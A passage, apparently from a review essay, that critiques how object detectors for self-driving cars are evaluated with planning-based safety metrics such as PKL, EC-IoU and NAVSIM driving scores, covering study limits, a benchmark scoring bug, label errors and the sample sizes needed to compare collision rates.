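| All | 1.79 / 0.30 | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.65 / 0.65 |
| Rain | 2.52 / 0.28 | 1.12 / 0.42 | 0.98 / 0.56 |
| Night | 1.22 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.37 | 0.25 / 0.39 |
| Vehicle stationary | 0.53 / 0.37 | 0.13 / 0.49 | 0.14 / 0.62 |
| Vehicle at 2 to 4 m/s | 3.58 / 0.31 | 1.24 / 0.49 | 1.18 / 0.63 |
| Up to 10 objects | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.38 | 0.12 / 0.48 |
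| 51 to 60 objects | 2.82 / 0.30 | 1.37 / 0.51 | 1.11 / 0.65 |

The three rank in the same order overall on both metrics, but the metrics often differ on which conditions are difficult. In crowded scenes, PKL gets worse while mean average precision improves. PKL also gets worse at junctions, where mean average precision barely changes. Both get worse in rain.

The night results are the most worrying for pedestrian safety. MonoDIS loses nearly three quarters of its mean average precision at night, yet its PKL improves. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. That would make the typical night frame easy, but it wouldn't make a pedestrian on an unlit road any safer. Using the median makes this problem worse. Guo and colleagues chose it to limit the influence of outliers, but dangerous misses are outliers. A detector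 could fail disastrously in a tenth of frames, and its median PKL might hardly change.

No vehicle drove in this study. It shows where two scores disagree but can't show which of them is right.

### Human judges and planned paths

Philion and colleagues surveyed people about scenes where PKL and NDS disagreed, and 79% of the answers agreed with PKL. The survey covered only 75 scenes, with about ten answers each, and people looking at the same scene tend to agree. Even if people always agreed about a scene, leaving only 75 independent answers, the 95% interval would be about 70% to 88%, well above half.

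However, Philion and colleagues created the errors artificially by shifting the labeled boxes by about 10 cm, removing 5% of the objects and adding exactly one phantom object to each frame. Real detectors make more systematic errors, such as missing the same half-hidden person for two seconds. The animations also lasted only two seconds.

In *Object criticality for safer navigation*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi used their criticality weights to decide which boxes the planner should receive, and measured the effect with PKL. They tested two detectors, REG and FCOS3D, on ten nuScenes sequences. Removing boxes with low criticality improved REG's mean PKL from 79.0 to 43.8 but barely changed FCOS3D's, from 4.10 to 4.08. They chose the criticality cutoff on the same ten sequences, and the options included zero, which removes no boxes, so the chosen cutoff couldn't make the result worse.

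REG's improvement is less impressive than it looks. Guo and colleagues report a mean PKL of 54.6 on the nuScenes validation set when the planner receives no detections. REG's unfiltered output therefore seems to have been worse for this planner than an empty list, although REG's result comes from ten sequences and the 54.6 from the whole set. Something in REG's boxes, perhaps their orientation or speed, was distorting the planner's output, and removing almost any of them might have helped.

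Ceccarelli and Montecchi also tried the opposite change, keeping every box with high criticality even if the detector's confidence was low. This change matters more for missed people. PKL did not improve. REG's best mean was 81.4, slightly worse than before, because the planner also had to avoid many objects that didn't exist. In one scene they selected, the change restored a bus that the confidence threshold had removed, and the planned path moved closer to the correct one. They acknowledge that PKL measures the change in a path and not its safety, so the experiment doesn't show whether keeping such boxes would prevent collisions.

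### Training for safety

If a metric captures what causes collisions, training a network to do better on it should reduce them. Liao and colleagues tried this in 2026 with SparseDrive, a network that learns detection and planning together. They added EC-IoU, their overlap measure that gives more weight to the near side of an object, to the training objective. Averaged over ten training runs, the stronger of two weightings cut the collision rate by 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. EC-IoU rose from 42.5% to 43.3%, but NDS, the standard score, fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a developer choosing by NDS would have kept the version with more collisions.

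This evidence is weaker than collisions in closed-loop driving would be, because Liao and colleagues used recorded nuScenes scenes, where a collision means that a planned path overlaps another road user's recorded position. According to *NeuroNCAP*, which tests planners in simulated emergencies, nuScenes contains normal driving in which no collisions occur. The nuScenes validation set has 150 sequences of 20 seconds with labels twice a second, or about 6,000 frames. If the network makes one plan per frame, the number of plans with a collision fell from about seven to about five. Repeating the training ten times averages out random variation in training, but all ten runs were tested on the same few difficult scenes.

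### A driver that ignores everyone

Collisions are so rare in recordings that researchers often use broader driving scores, which combine safety with progress, comfort and obedience to traffic rules. Such a score can measure perception quality only if it depends on the other road users. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked whether NAVSIM's score does. NAVSIM is a benchmark that simulates how a vehicle would follow a planner's proposed path in a recorded scene and scores the result.

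They wrote two artificial drivers that receive no information about other road users. One drives straight ahead, and the other follows the planned route. The middle column of the table gives the drivers' scores over 12,146 scenes, using the software versions specified in the benchmark's documentation. The last column gives their scores after Wei and colleagues replaced one faulty step in the calculation.

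| Driver | Score with the documented software | Score with the faulty step replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Drives straight, ignores everyone | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Follows the route, ignores everyone | 79.2 | 45.1 |
| Recorded human driver | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| PDM-Closed, a planner that reacts to others | 67.1 | 86.2 |

The fault lay in how the benchmark reconstructs the vehicle's speed from its planned positions. In one case it calculated a starting speed of −491 m/s instead of about 12.5 m/s. Errors like this sent simulated vehicles kilometres off the road, which should have given them a score near zero. But NAVSIM doesn't penalise breaking a rule if the recorded human driver broke it too, since the human may have had a good reason. The human's path went through the same faulty calculation and also left the road in simulation, so the benchmark didn't penalise nearly all of these violations.

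The failure depends on which versions of the numerical software are installed. With a fresh installation, Wei and colleagues reproduced it in all 32 scenes they tried, but the same scoring code ran without it on other versions. Because publications rarely state these versions, nobody knows how many published results it affected.

Before comparing detectors by a driving score, an evaluator can run the planner with an empty list of objects. If the vehicle scores about as well as it does with the true list, the score can't show whether a detector misses people. Even with the faulty step replaced, the driver that follows its route and ignores everyone gets 45.1 points, more than half of PDM-Closed's 86.2, because staying on the road and making progress also earn points. A detector could occasionally miss someone in the lane and lose very few points. Evaluators should therefore report the number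 of collisions separately from the combined score.

### Thresholds, labels and rare collisions

The confidence threshold can decide which detector scores better. Guo and colleagues recalculated PKL, where lower is better, with different thresholds for cars. At 0.2, MEGVII was better than Noah (0.85 against 0.93). At 0.3, Noah was better (0.71 against 0.77), and at 0.5 it was much better (0.64 against 0.90). Schreier and colleagues ran all 16 detectors at 0.3, so their collision counts may partly reflect how well that threshold suited each detector, whereas AP covers many thresholds.

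Each closed-loop study also used only one simulator and one planner to turn detections into driving. In the car park, the vehicle could only brake. Schreier and colleagues warn that another planner might depend on different features of the detections, and Philion and colleagues regard simulators as biased measures of performance on real roads.

Unlike real recordings, simulators have exact labels. When Penquitt and colleagues corrected the labels of several datasets, the ranking of detectors hardly changed, but they used ordinary scores that average over thousands of objects. Safety metrics depend on far fewer people, so each bad label matters more. Suppose two detectors really miss 0.5% and 1% of the people close to the vehicle, and 2% of the labels mark people who aren't there. Both detectors correctly report nothing at those labels, but this is counted as a miss, so the measured miss rates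 are about 2.5% and 3%. The second detector really misses twice as many people as the first, but its measured miss rate is only about a fifth higher.

A missing label can even reverse the result. If the annotators had overlooked P1, the person in the lane in the crossing scene, X's failure to report P1 would count as correct. Y's box on P1 would be scored as a phantom directly in front of the vehicle, which is the kind of error that danger-weighted precision and PKL penalize most. Evaluators who use these metrics should manually check the labels behind the largest penalties.

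Collisions are rare, so even with better labels, it takes many encounters to tell whether one detector leads to fewer collisions than another. Researchers would need about 4,700 simulated encounters with each detector, compared with the 100 in the car park, to have an 80% chance of telling a collision rate of 1% from one of 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level. Simulating only emergencies produces more collisions, but the result then depends on which emergencies the researchers choose.

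Researchers could save many of those runs by copying the design of the survey about PKL and driving only with pairs of detectors that a safety metric and AP rank in opposite orders, to find out which detector of each pair hits fewer people. Driving with a pair that both metrics rank in the same order would reveal little about which metric is better.
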